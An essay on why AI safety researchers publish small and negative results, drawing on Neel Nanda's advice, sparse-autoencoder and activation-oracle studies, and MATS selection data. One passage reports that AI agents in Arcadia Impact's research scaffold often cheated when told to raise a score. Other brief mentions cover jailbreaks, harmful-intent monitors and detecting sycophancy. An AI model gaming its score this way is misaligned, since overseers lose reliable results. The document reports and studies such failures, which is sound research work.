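# Publishing small, partial and negative results in AI safety research

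## What the advice says and when it applies

Research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, produces many small results and many failures. A negative result means that a method did not work or that an expected effect did not appear. A partial result answers only some of the question or leaves it undecided. Researchers often never write these projects up, so successes are overrepresented in the published record, which is known as the file-drawer problem. A write-up here means any document that lets other people understand and check a project, whether it is a short blog post or a conference paper.

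Suppose a newcomer suspects that a language model has a simple internal representation of its own uncertainty. She spends two weeks testing the idea on a freely available model. She finds the signal on some prompts but not others, and a cruder method, just reading the model's output, predicts its uncertainty nearly as well. She now has some code, a dozen plots and a different idea that looks better. She has to decide whether to spend several more days writing up the old one.

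Neel Nanda would often advise a researcher to publish small, partial or negative results, with conditions. Nanda runs the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. He also mentors at MATS, a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, and has worked with about 60 fellows. Much of the informal discussion of such work happens on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers post results and debate them in the comments.

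Most of Nanda's advice on write-ups is in a guide he updated in September 2025 for people who want to enter interpretability, many of them without a supervisor. He wrote it for a field in which one person with a rented computer can run an experiment in an afternoon. He hopes his account of research carries over to other empirical sciences with quick feedback, but it fits less well where a single experiment takes months.

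### The stages

Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics. In that time they should learn enough linear algebra and programming to build a small language model and use the standard techniques for looking inside one. He then wants them to start doing research, even if they do it badly.

Nanda advises people learning to do research to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They may write up a good result, but he does not treat that as the purpose. He ranks research skills by how soon a person gets feedback on them, and wants people to practise those with the fastest feedback first. A bug in an experiment shows up within minutes or hours, whereas it can take months to find out whether one has good ideas. He does ask researchers to spend at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked and what they would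 do differently.

The next stage is research sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher should by default switch to another project, unless the current one looks truly promising. Nanda expects projects at this stage to fail often, and he worries about people who get stuck on one because they cannot bear to give it up. He urges people to write for the public from this stage on.

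The stages are based on a picture of research as a cycle. The cycle begins with ideation, when the researcher chooses a problem. During exploration she has no definite hypothesis and may not even know the right question, so she tries to gain information as fast as she can. Nanda's rule of thumb for beginners is to change approach after two hours without learning anything. Understanding starts once she has a hypothesis precise enough to test, and she then tries to convince herself that it is true or false. In distillation she compresses her findings into a few claims and gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider, who needs more evidence than she did because they have not watched the experiments run.

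This picture helps with the newcomer's case, although Nanda does not apply it quite this way. A project that ended during exploration has usually left its author with little more than impressions. But if she tested a hypothesis and got a negative result, she has something to distil.

### Nanda's reasons

His simplest reason is that research does not matter if nobody reads it, because he thinks the purpose of research is to add to what people know. He also thinks that writing improves the work. People often understand their own project properly only when they write it up, and in doing so they notice a limitation or an experiment they forgot to run. He therefore objects to leaving the writing until the end, and typically tells his MATS fellows to begin distilling their work a month before a conference deadline. A private document would bring much of this benefit, so this second reason supports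 writing up results more strongly than it supports publishing them.

Publishing also matters for careers. Nanda calls public research the best credential for a newcomer seeking a job, a PhD place or a mentor, and he thinks good work counts whoever wrote it. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he often cares more about whether someone has done something interesting than whether they belong to a particular lab. This fits how he selects applicants to his MATS stream, who spend about 12 hours on a research problem and submit a write-up (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*).

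Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers by 2025 and bases his argument on that experience. He gives no figures for how many people read a typical sprint write-up or how many careers such write-ups have helped.

### Which results qualify

Nanda's advice is narrower than "publish everything". He leaves the write-up optional for the throwaway projects, which may number half a dozen or more. In his overview, he asks for good public write-ups of the sprints that went well, and later he encourages anyone who learned something interesting from a project to turn it into a paper. Publishing everything would also mean publishing information hazards, which are true findings whose publication could help someone cause harm.

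Judging by Nanda's remarks on negative results, the newcomer's two-week sprint "went well" if it established something definite, including that an idea fails. He says people often make the mistake of stretching weak evidence to find a positive result, because they think nothing else is worth sharing. In his opinion, a negative or inconclusive result with a good analysis is much better than a poorly supported positive one, and he often thinks well of researchers who release nuanced negative results.

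In the comparison, Nanda praises only negative results that come "with a good analysis", or words close to that. A null finding may only mean that the code had a bug or that the researcher gave up early, and readers cannot tell unless the author has checked. The habits he recommends for any project apply here too. Researchers should show randomly chosen examples as well as striking ones, make clear which claims they settled on before seeing the data, and share their code where practical. They should also compare their method with a baseline, the simpler or standard method that people would otherwise use, and put as much effort into the baseline as into their own method.

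Nanda asks for evidence strong enough to meaningfully inform someone's opinion. Polish is unnecessary. The newcomer's result could pass this test if other people are considering the same idea, since learning that plain reading does nearly as well would lower their expectations of it. If she has looked at six prompts and has no clear view of what happened, it probably does not pass.

### The formats

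Nanda suggests that people who find public writing intimidating start with a private document shared with a few friends or collaborators. The next step is a blog post, on a personal site or LessWrong, which he considers the simplest and least formal kind of public output. Nobody else has to accept a post, so the author alone decides how good it must be before it goes out.

A paper on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, is more legible to academics than a blog post. Nanda thinks that turning a high-quality blog post into an arXiv paper takes little extra effort, though a first-time author needs an endorsement from an established one. Workshops, which are small meetings attached to large conferences, do review papers, but their bar is much lower than the conference's. An author can also submit the same work to the conference if the workshop is "non-archival",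 meaning that it does not count as formal publication.

Conference papers rank highest, because the big machine learning conferences have the same role as leading journals in other fields. Nanda says these papers take a fair bit more effort, and he recommends working with someone who knows the conventions. He also considers the reviewing noisy, citing a NeurIPS experiment which suggested that an independent committee would have rejected half of the papers chosen as "spotlights".

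He thinks people generally overestimate the bar for arXiv and for workshops. This is easy to believe about arXiv, since it doesn't send papers to referees. As for workshops, he co-organises the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, so he has seen what people submit. A paper that clears either bar may still go unread.

He is ambivalent about conferences. He warns that researchers who aim for acceptance from the start may choose questions that look good over questions that matter, and may collect the kind of evidence that reviewers like. This is a danger for small or negative results, because the obvious way to make one look like a conference paper is to claim more than it shows.

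### Stopping a project and reporting it

The advice to "switch by default" is compatible with the advice to "write it up" because stopping a project and reporting it are separate decisions. Whether the newcomer should continue depends on what another two weeks would yield on this project, compared with two weeks on her new idea. Whether she should report depends on what she has established in the past two weeks and whether a few days of writing would get it across to someone. She can abandon the project for good and still post four pages on why. Writing does take days she could spend on research, which is a reason to start with a modest format.

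*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), a blog post from Nanda's own MATS stream, shows the advice in use. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's internal activity. The technique had shown promise, and Arya Jakkli, working under Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, tried it on tasks relevant to safety. The results were mostly negative. About half of the oracle's answers across 77 probes were vague or generic. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model gave it, the oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem.

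Jakkli also tested whether the oracle could detect answers that the model had changed to suit the user's stated preference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the oracle scored 0.60 at best, compared with 0.77 for a simple classifier using the same internal activity. The post notes that 0.77 is probably too high, because Jakkli tested the classifier on its own training data. It also describes the tasks on which the oracle did show some signal, and acknowledges that the tests may have been the wrong ones. This is roughly what a good analysis of a failure looks like. The work later became a paper, which the machine learning conference ICML lists as *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*.

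A MATS sprint then worked on the faults that Jakkli had described. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Nanda, changed the training recipe in four ways. Both the paper and its LessWrong version call the gains in capability "marginal", although the team found the new oracles much more convenient to use. The team still published the work and released its set of tests for others to run. The ICML abstract is slightly more positive, reporting "modest but significant improvements" on vagueness and hallucination, and it also mentions some preliminary negative results.

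These cases show that Nanda's stream publishes modest and negative findings. They include only work that somebody chose to write up, so they don't show how many of the stream's sprints went unpublished. They also came from funded, full-time fellows with an experienced mentor.

Nanda has meanwhile changed his mind about what to work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes his team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out a network's full mechanism, and towards problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI go well. This change is about which projects to choose, but it probably makes clear negative results more common, because a method tested on a practical task can clearly fail to beat the baseline. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's internal activity into separate, understandable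 features, failed this way in the team's own tests.

Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wrote that jobs and funding in AI safety are biased against ambitious research, and he thanked the people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. His complaint bears on Nanda's scheme, although he was not discussing write-ups. If public output is the best credential, newcomers have a motive to pick questions they can settle in two weeks. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less keen on ambition in his reply to Braun. He thinks mechanistic interpretability was probably bad for AI safety overall, because of what its researchers could have done instead. He wishes they had either been pragmatic earlier or been much more careful in claiming progress on ambitious goals. Nanda would be unlikely to accept this verdict on his field, but he also asks newcomers to be careful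 in their claims.

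## What other researchers learn from a negative result

Nanda prefers an honest negative result to a poorly supported positive one, and he wants people to publish because publishing adds to what others know. How much a failed project adds depends on what is missing from the published record and on how good the test was.

### The file-drawer problem in numbers

Suppose 20 teams independently test a method that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, a result that looks like success but is only luck. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one team gets a positive result. If teams publish only their positive results, readers will probably see at least one success and none of the failures.

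If 20 teams test a method and only one, by luck, gets a positive result and publishes it, that team may have done nothing wrong and may describe its own experiment accurately. Readers are misled because they don't know about the other 19 results. With all 20, they could see that the method succeeded only once. If it really worked, and each test had an 80% chance of detecting that, it would have succeeded about 16 times.

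Unpublished studies are usually impossible to count. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) got round this by following 221 studies from one American programme, which runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. The programme reviews proposals rigorously before accepting them, so bad designs are unlikely to explain the null results (those that found no effect). Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all.

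*Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, reports that only 20% of the null results appeared in print. The write-up rate was 60 percentage points higher for strong results than for null ones, so researchers wrote up at most 40% of the null results. At least three-quarters of the unpublished null results were therefore never written up, so editors could not have rejected them.

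Franco and colleagues studied social science, and AI safety may differ. AI safety researchers can publish blog posts without an editor's approval, but most of the unpublished results in the social science sample were never written up, a problem that blogs don't solve.

### How much a failed test should change someone's mind

A researcher who thinks a method has an even chance of working should lower that estimate after reading that a test of it found no effect. The size of the change depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it would have detected a real effect.

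Say the power was 80%. A working method would then fail the test 20% of the time, and a useless one 95% of the time. Since she started at even odds, the probability that the method works is now 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. If the power was only 30%, a working method would fail 70% of the time, and the probability that it works is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. In that case she has learned very little, because the method would probably have failed the test whether or not it works.

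Five independent failures at 30% power lower the probability that the effect is real to about 18%, nearly as low as a single failure at 80% power would. But five newcomers who copied the same tutorial code may share a bug, in which case their failures together are little more evidence than one failure.

Interpretability researchers rarely calculate the power of a test, so a reader has to judge it from the write-up. The most direct way to help the reader is to include a check that the set-up can detect an effect already known to exist. The newcomer who looked for a representation of uncertainty could run the same code on a property that other people have already located in that model. If her code misses that property too, her null result mainly reflects the limits of her code, not whether the model represents uncertainty.

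Randomly chosen examples let readers judge whether the method or the scoring failed. With the code, they can look for bugs and repeat the test on a newer model. Readers also need a strong baseline, because "it didn't work" usually means that it did no better than a simpler method. The author should also state which model and tasks the result covers, how many examples were used and how much effort went into the attempt. Otherwise people may abandon related ideas that nobody has tested.

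### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

By early 2025 interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but it was hard to tell how well SAEs worked because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, published a post testing SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability.

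The detector also had to work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The team used four jailbreaks in training and kept two others for the final test. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model to count the words in a nasty sentence. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the final test had 3,850 from different datasets.

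The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The SAE classifier could use only a few SAE features. The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts, since it learns directly from labelled examples. They thought the SAE classifier might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

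Instead, the linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

The team then looked for ways the test might be unfair. Their SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations, so they trained new ones on chat data and adapted the old ones to it. Adapting the old ones closed only about half of the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information the task needed.

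These checks make the failure informative. The linear probe's near-perfect score also shows that the model contained the information and that the data could reveal it, so a broken experiment probably doesn't explain the failure.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in an early version of the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways, which helped the linear probe too, so the final comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

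#### What the team changed

The team called the result disheartening but said it would not have changed their plans by itself, because SAEs might be badly suited to that one task. But other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for other tasks, such as steering a model's behaviour or making it forget things. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. The file-drawer problem strengthens this argument, since successes should be overrepresented in the published record.

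The researchers paused fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and turned to comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reached broadly similar conclusions over a wide range of datasets. Simple baselines matched SAEs even at spotting faults in data. In a blog post about the work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline, and then the advantage disappeared. A less careful group could have published each of those early gains as a success. The two projects are not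 fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also comments on how few negative results had been published about SAEs on practical tasks. At least one of them was hard to find. A commenter on the DeepMind post recalled a 2023 MATS project which found that linear probes classified very well but relied mostly on accidental patterns. That result appeared only as one figure in a paper about something else, and the commenter thought in hindsight that it had deserved its own paper.

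#### Objections to the test

Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair to SAEs. The researchers had chosen a human concept, labelled examples of it and trained a probe to find it. An SAE gets no labels, and its purpose is to find the concepts the model itself uses. The model's version of "harmful intent" might differ slightly from the one in the dataset, in which case an SAE that correctly found the model's version would score lower. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

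The post partly concedes this. Its authors had become unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on their task. The post still counts the result against SAEs as a practical tool, because people want to detect harmful intent whether or not the model treats it as a basic concept. I think this is right for monitoring, where a developer knows what to look for and can collect examples. The argument is much less convincing for discovering problems nobody has thought of.

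A third commenter argued that interpretability is most valuable where researchers cannot collect data that isolates what they are looking for. The commenter gave the example of a classifier that relied on gender when it should not have. Researchers had used SAE features to remove the gender information without any examples labelled by gender. The commenter acknowledged that deleting certain words also works well on that task. Someone else doubted that the problem would come up often in practice if people put serious effort into making the data.

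The post gives researchers a good reason to start with a linear probe when they want to monitor a model for a known kind of misuse. They still have a reason to try an SAE when exploring an unfamiliar dataset. The post also advises people who continue working on SAEs to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks and to spend less time improving the standard scores.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites the growing number of negative results as a reason to test SAEs directly. The researchers built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

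### Smaller projects

The DeepMind post had eight authors and drew on a large earlier investment in SAEs. Most failed projects are more like the three in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, by Boris the Brave, who was on sabbatical and learning the field. That post describes each project in a few paragraphs and links to longer notes.

One negative result came from Boris, who followed up a paper which found that language models represent numbers on a helix when they add. Multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so Boris tested whether models multiply by using a similar helix of logarithms. Boris found a direction in the model's activity that tracked the logarithm, but removing it had no significant effect, and Boris did not find the circular part of the helix. A later researcher would know to test whether the model uses such a direction before building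 a theory on it, and that the original paper's Fourier analysis does not suit this case.

In another project, Boris trained a small network to memorise random true-or-false facts, hoping to understand how it stored them. Nanda had already warned that the problem was "cursed". Boris adds that the network exploits coincidences among the facts, so there may be no meaningful structure to find. The network stored about two bits per parameter, which Boris later learned was a standard result. Someone considering the same project now has a reason to avoid it and knows they needn't repeat that measurement.

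The last project is less useful to others. Boris tried a variant of the SAE that needs less compute and improved one of its scores by 10%. He stopped because he wasn't convinced that its features were good enough and was busy with other things. The post gives no measure of their quality, so readers can't check his judgment. A commenter who had praised the post for including code later noticed that this project's code was private.

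The same commenter wanted to hear more about blunders and about projects that had ended earlier, because newcomers tend to repeat the same mistakes. Other readers objected to the word "failed", and Boris called the next post *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. It describes an attempt to control how much attention a model pays to each instruction. People often put important instructions in capitals, so Boris looked for an "uppercase" direction inside the model and strengthened it on chosen words. The first results were promising, but on a more advanced model any change made the text less prominent. A second attempt, using a direction learned from training data, worked no better. Anyone who pursues this idea should test it on the more advanced model first.

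One reader of *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* liked the projects but found it hard to call them safety research. The objection is fair for some of them, such as a personality quiz for chatbots and an exercise in making code run faster. A clear result is of little use to safety researchers if none of their decisions depends on it.

#### Activation oracles

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* gave later researchers more to work with, because Jakkli tested why the oracle's answers were sometimes right. Much of an oracle's training is predicting the words near the point where it reads the other model's activity, so it can seem to reveal the other model's reasoning when it is only recovering nearby text.

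To separate the two, Jakkli gave the model puzzles with a necessary fact missing and inserted wording the model had produced for the complete versions. The oracle then read activity from the same words in both versions, although the model lacked information in only one. It classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. In another experiment, on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered at least as well without any activity to read as with it, presumably because it already knew the facts.

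However, when Jakkli nudged the model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future studies always control for nearby text and run the oracle without any activity.

Jakkli's negative result was probably too pessimistic about detecting sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Bauer and colleagues reused several of the tasks and found that the oracles tended to answer "No". When the team counted right and wrong answers, the original oracle did no better than chance at detecting sycophancy. When they instead compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" in each case, it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Jakkli's best score on the same kind of scale was 0.60, but it came from only 20 prompts,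 so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

A poor scoring rule can hide a real signal, which lowers a test's power. Bauer and colleagues could find this problem because Jakkli had described the tasks in enough detail to reuse. They also found that oracles do better when given a longer stretch of activity, and that asking the same question ten times helps. On a task where the oracle had to extract a secret word, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the team kept only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Someone testing an oracle today can use these findings to avoid repeating the weaknesses of Jakkli's experiment.

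#### An automated research system

Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports a different kind of failure. The organisation's alignment team built a scaffold, software that organises AI agents to do research. A researcher supplies a task and a way to measure success, and one agent writes the scoring program. Other agents then work on the task while a supervising agent reads their transcripts and can restart or redirect them. The system scores their final work on a separate test they cannot see.

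The team hoped the scaffold would speed up its own research, but few of its researchers used it, mostly because it added little to their existing ways of working. It did well on narrow tasks with a clear measure of success, but by the time a project had become such a task, most of the work was already done. The team spent most of its time thinking about threats, designing experiments and deciding what to do next, and it found current models very poor at interpreting results and choosing interesting questions.

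Trying to fix the agents' behaviour created more problems. When the team told the agents to improve the score, the agents often cheated. When the team told them to do good science and treat the score as an imperfect guide, they cheated less but ran too many control experiments on uninteresting points. Each new instruction or component also made the scaffold harder to use. The transcripts were still useful for studying how automated research goes wrong, and the team now plans to use them to test ways of monitoring it.

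Before building a similar scaffold, another safety group could record how its researchers spend a few weeks and check how much of that time goes on tasks with a clear measure of success. If the share is small, the scaffold probably won't save much time. Arcadia Impact warns that its findings may not apply to other scaffolds and may date quickly as models improve. The post gives no figures for how many researchers tried the system or how long tasks took with and without it, so a group with a better scaffold or a newer model would have to measure the benefit for itself.

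## What a write-up shows employers and mentors

A write-up can help its author even when it teaches other researchers little. Boris the Brave measured how much a small network could memorise and got an answer that turned out to be a standard result. An employer reading the post could still see that Boris had run the experiment competently.

Employers can't judge work that an applicant never wrote up. Suppose the newcomer who looked for a representation of uncertainty applies for a research job and gives the project one line on her CV. That line doesn't show how long she worked on it or how carefully. If she links to a write-up with code, a reader can check whether her plots support her claims and judge whether she chose a good question and stopped at a sensible point. She also reports that reading the model's output did nearly as well as her method. She could have left that comparison out,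 so including it is some evidence of her honesty.

A write-up is stronger evidence of ability the more often good researchers produce one like it compared with weak researchers. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would do the job well, and 12 of those 20 have a sound write-up, as do 8 of the other 80. An applicant with a write-up then has a 60% chance of being good, compared with 20% for all applicants and 10% for those without one. If faking becomes easy and 32 of the 80 weak applicants, instead of 8, can produce a write-up that looks just as sound, the 60% falls to about 27%.

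Nanda likewise says that hiring managers have to make uncertain decisions with little information. Every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit, so managers rely on evidence that is hard to fake. If an applicant has a strong enough record of public research, he says, interviewers may only need to check for red flags and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

Language models have made fluent prose much easier to fake, so it shows less about an author than it once did. Nanda lets applicants to his MATS stream use language models for code and writing because he wants to see how well they work with the tools they would use in practice, but he rejects documents that read like "LLM slop". The choice of question and the checks on the result probably show more about an author than the prose does, especially if the author can defend them in conversation.

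### Nanda's application task

For the round that closed in August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could study the field for as long as they liked beforehand and take up to two extra hours for an executive summary. They then sent him the summary and a write-up of what they had learned.

Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a paid, five-week online trial ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would go on to the full 12-week programme in Berkeley, chosen mainly for their work in the sprint. He therefore judges people on two short projects, and neither leaves much time to finish a paper.

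His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the evidence clearly. He also looks for technical skill, scepticism, pragmatism and good taste, by which he means choosing interesting problems and making good decisions along the way. Because he respects honest negative results, an applicant can show all of these even if the hypothesis turned out to be false. A failed project would score poorly if the applicant never worked out why it failed.

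Applicants may submit earlier work, such as an old blog post, but Nanda holds it to a higher standard, which seems fair because they may have spent months on it. Applicants send him their write-ups privately, so his process shows that a mentor finds short write-ups useful, but not that people should post them. The main advantage of a public write-up is that its author can show it to many assessors, including some who never asked for it.

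The task seems to let in people without a research record. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in an earlier cohort, MATS 8.0, had little interpretability experience. In the same round, five people who got no further than the trial phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Those people had already passed a competitive first stage and had his help, so a newcomer working alone shouldn't expect the same benefits from a two-week project.

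### Tests, references and CVs

Most of the detailed evidence on how MATS chooses people comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, on a website without MATS branding. It is probably internal work, because it uses application records and mentors' ratings that an outsider probably wouldn't have. MATS's official application page describes a similar process but doesn't give the figures found in the analyses, so those figures are best treated as provisional.

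In the summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied. A language model graded their materials, and in most cases the score determined who reached the mentors. For empirical researchers, half of the score was for research skills, and the system discounted experience in distant fields by 40%. A small project on an AI safety question might therefore help an experienced researcher from another field, though nobody has tested this.

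Some of Nanda's trainees also went through this central process, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares the two. Of 23 trainees, 14 failed the central screen, but mentors ranked 8 of those 14 as people they would like to work with. They ranked 5 of the 9 who passed the same way, which is almost the same proportion. Watching people do research seems to have revealed ability that the central score missed. But the rankings may have come from Nanda, in which case they only show that his judgment differed from the central scores.

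Applicants can also stand out through a test. MATS sent mentors 14 applicants who had missed the cut-off but scored in the top 10% on CodeSignal, a programming test. The mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 weakest applicants who had qualified in the normal way. However, across three earlier cohorts, CodeSignal scores had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated people's work. Assessors can evidently favour a signal that is hard to fake and still learn little from it about research ability, and the same could be true of publications.

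MATS has since changed its process. Empirical applicants for the winter 2027 programme took one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, and mentors often add their own interviews and work tests. MATS asks every applicant for two referees but contacts them only for selected candidates. It does not list a publication among the required application materials.

Nanda also considers other evidence when hiring at Google DeepMind. One of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers is that their engineering isn't strong enough. A notebook of experiments, which is all that many small projects need, won't show that someone can work in a large codebase. He gives little weight to most references because he thinks referees routinely exaggerate, but he trusts people he knows. This is one reason he recommends mentoring programmes, where an established researcher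 gets to know a newcomer's work well enough to vouch for it.

When MATS surveyed its alumni in late 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents said the programme had increased their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. A stronger CV may also reflect the MATS name as much as any publication, so the survey can't separate the value of a write-up from the value of having attended the programme.

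A reviewer of applications to MATS and to internships at CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, says that reviewers may spend only a few minutes on an application at first. The reviewer often assumes that a project description on a CV is too rosy, and finds code much more convincing. A tidy code page with the main plot at the top is enough. One clearly impressive project can help an application a lot, and if an applicant lists seven, the reviewer will probably look properly at only one or two. The reviewer rarely asks for work that is "available on request", so it is better for a newcomer to at least attach a link, even to a private document.

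### Publication records among MATS fellows

In MATS's review of its summer 2023 cohort of 60 fellows, Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that 75% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment when the programme ended. It was also the most common obstacle at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. The number of fellows who named it rose during the summer programme but fell during the winter one.

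MATS thought the winter fellows might have concentrated on a publishable project, while more of the summer fellows had changed direction repeatedly or done work they couldn't publish. This was an impression, and the two cohorts also had different fellows and mentors, but it points to a risk in Nanda's advice to switch projects by default after each sprint. Someone who switches six times and writes nothing has no public evidence of up to three months of research. Writing up the better sprints would avoid this.

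In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 68% of the 72 who replied had published alignment research during or since their time there. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, and 45% had written one. One alumnus said that the skills and workshop paper they gained at MATS led directly to a job in alignment. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those with something to report may have been more likely to reply.

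Publishing did not guarantee a job. In a four-month extension of the winter 2023–24 programme, about 75% of fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. Five months later, 3 of the 18 fellows who answered a follow-up were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier AI lab, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. Several worried they lacked the years of engineering experience these labs ask for, which fits what Nanda says about his own team.

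MATS's more recent analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (May 2026), found at least one tracked publication for 31 of 33 fellows in cohort 6.1, 47 of 75 in cohort 8.1 and 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0. These figures aren't directly comparable, because fellows in cohort 6.1 had had about two years to publish and those in 9.0 only about six months. The tracker also records papers and citations, so it may miss many of the blog posts that a small project is likely to produce.

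MATS then examined which parts of an application predicted later publication. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest single predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's previous publications, which MATS calls unsurprising because people who have published before tend to publish again. Predictions using all the available features scored between 0.72 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same fellows it had used to make them, and one cohort had only 21 fellows.

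An employer would care more about whether a publication record predicts good work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme. Together, the application features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* used four scores from human reviewers, including one for publication record, which together explained only 16% to 18% of the variation.

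On its summary page, MATS calls publication record the "most consistent signal across cohorts" and recommends that reviewers keep scoring it. The detailed results support a weaker claim. Cohort 7.0 had no score for publication record, so the signal can have been consistent in two cohorts at most, and it was clearest for predicting further publications. That may be enough reason to keep the question on the form, but it is a poor reason to think that people without publications will do worse research.

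This evidence doesn't show whether a modest write-up helps someone with no other work to show. Everyone in these comparisons had already won a place at MATS, so the people whom a first blog post might have helped most, or failed to help, are missing. The figures also don't show that publishing causes success. Able people with good mentors and free time are more likely to publish and to do well afterwards, and they might have done equally well without publishing. MATS could fairly easily test whether a write-up helps by giving reviewers the same applications with and without a short one and comparing the scores.

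The newcomer's case for writing up her two weeks of work therefore depends mostly on the signalling argument and on what a few assessors say they look for. I find that reasonably convincing for a first or second project, when she has no other evidence to offer. A fifth small write-up would probably add much less, and she might do better to spend the time improving her engineering or finding a mentor.

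### The cost to ambitious research

The incentive to pick quick questions matters most for the ambitious work that Braun defended in May 2026, which includes attempts to solve fundamental problems in controlling AI. A newcomer may have nothing to show for such a project after six months. Someone who spent that time on sprints could have several posts, and even an employer who values ambition might find the sprints easier to judge.

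In his reply, Buck Shlegeris agreed with Braun about jobs, because many are at AI companies that steer people towards the problems that matter to the company now, but he mostly disagreed about funding. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, added that the organization had made around $40 million of grants in the past year for mathematical work aimed at stronger safety guarantees, but didn't think this settled the matter. Braun answered that ambitious work can get funding, but that proposals without short-term milestones are very hard to evaluate, and that researchers who pursue them often give up much higher pay.

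Another commenter said that the typical AI safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, and should not be much more ambitious. Braun largely agreed. He encourages narrow projects, especially for new researchers, as long as they know they are choosing narrow work and why. This is close to Nanda's own staged plan. The incentive does more harm if it persists after training, when someone who could take on a hard problem keeps doing two-week projects because those got them hired.

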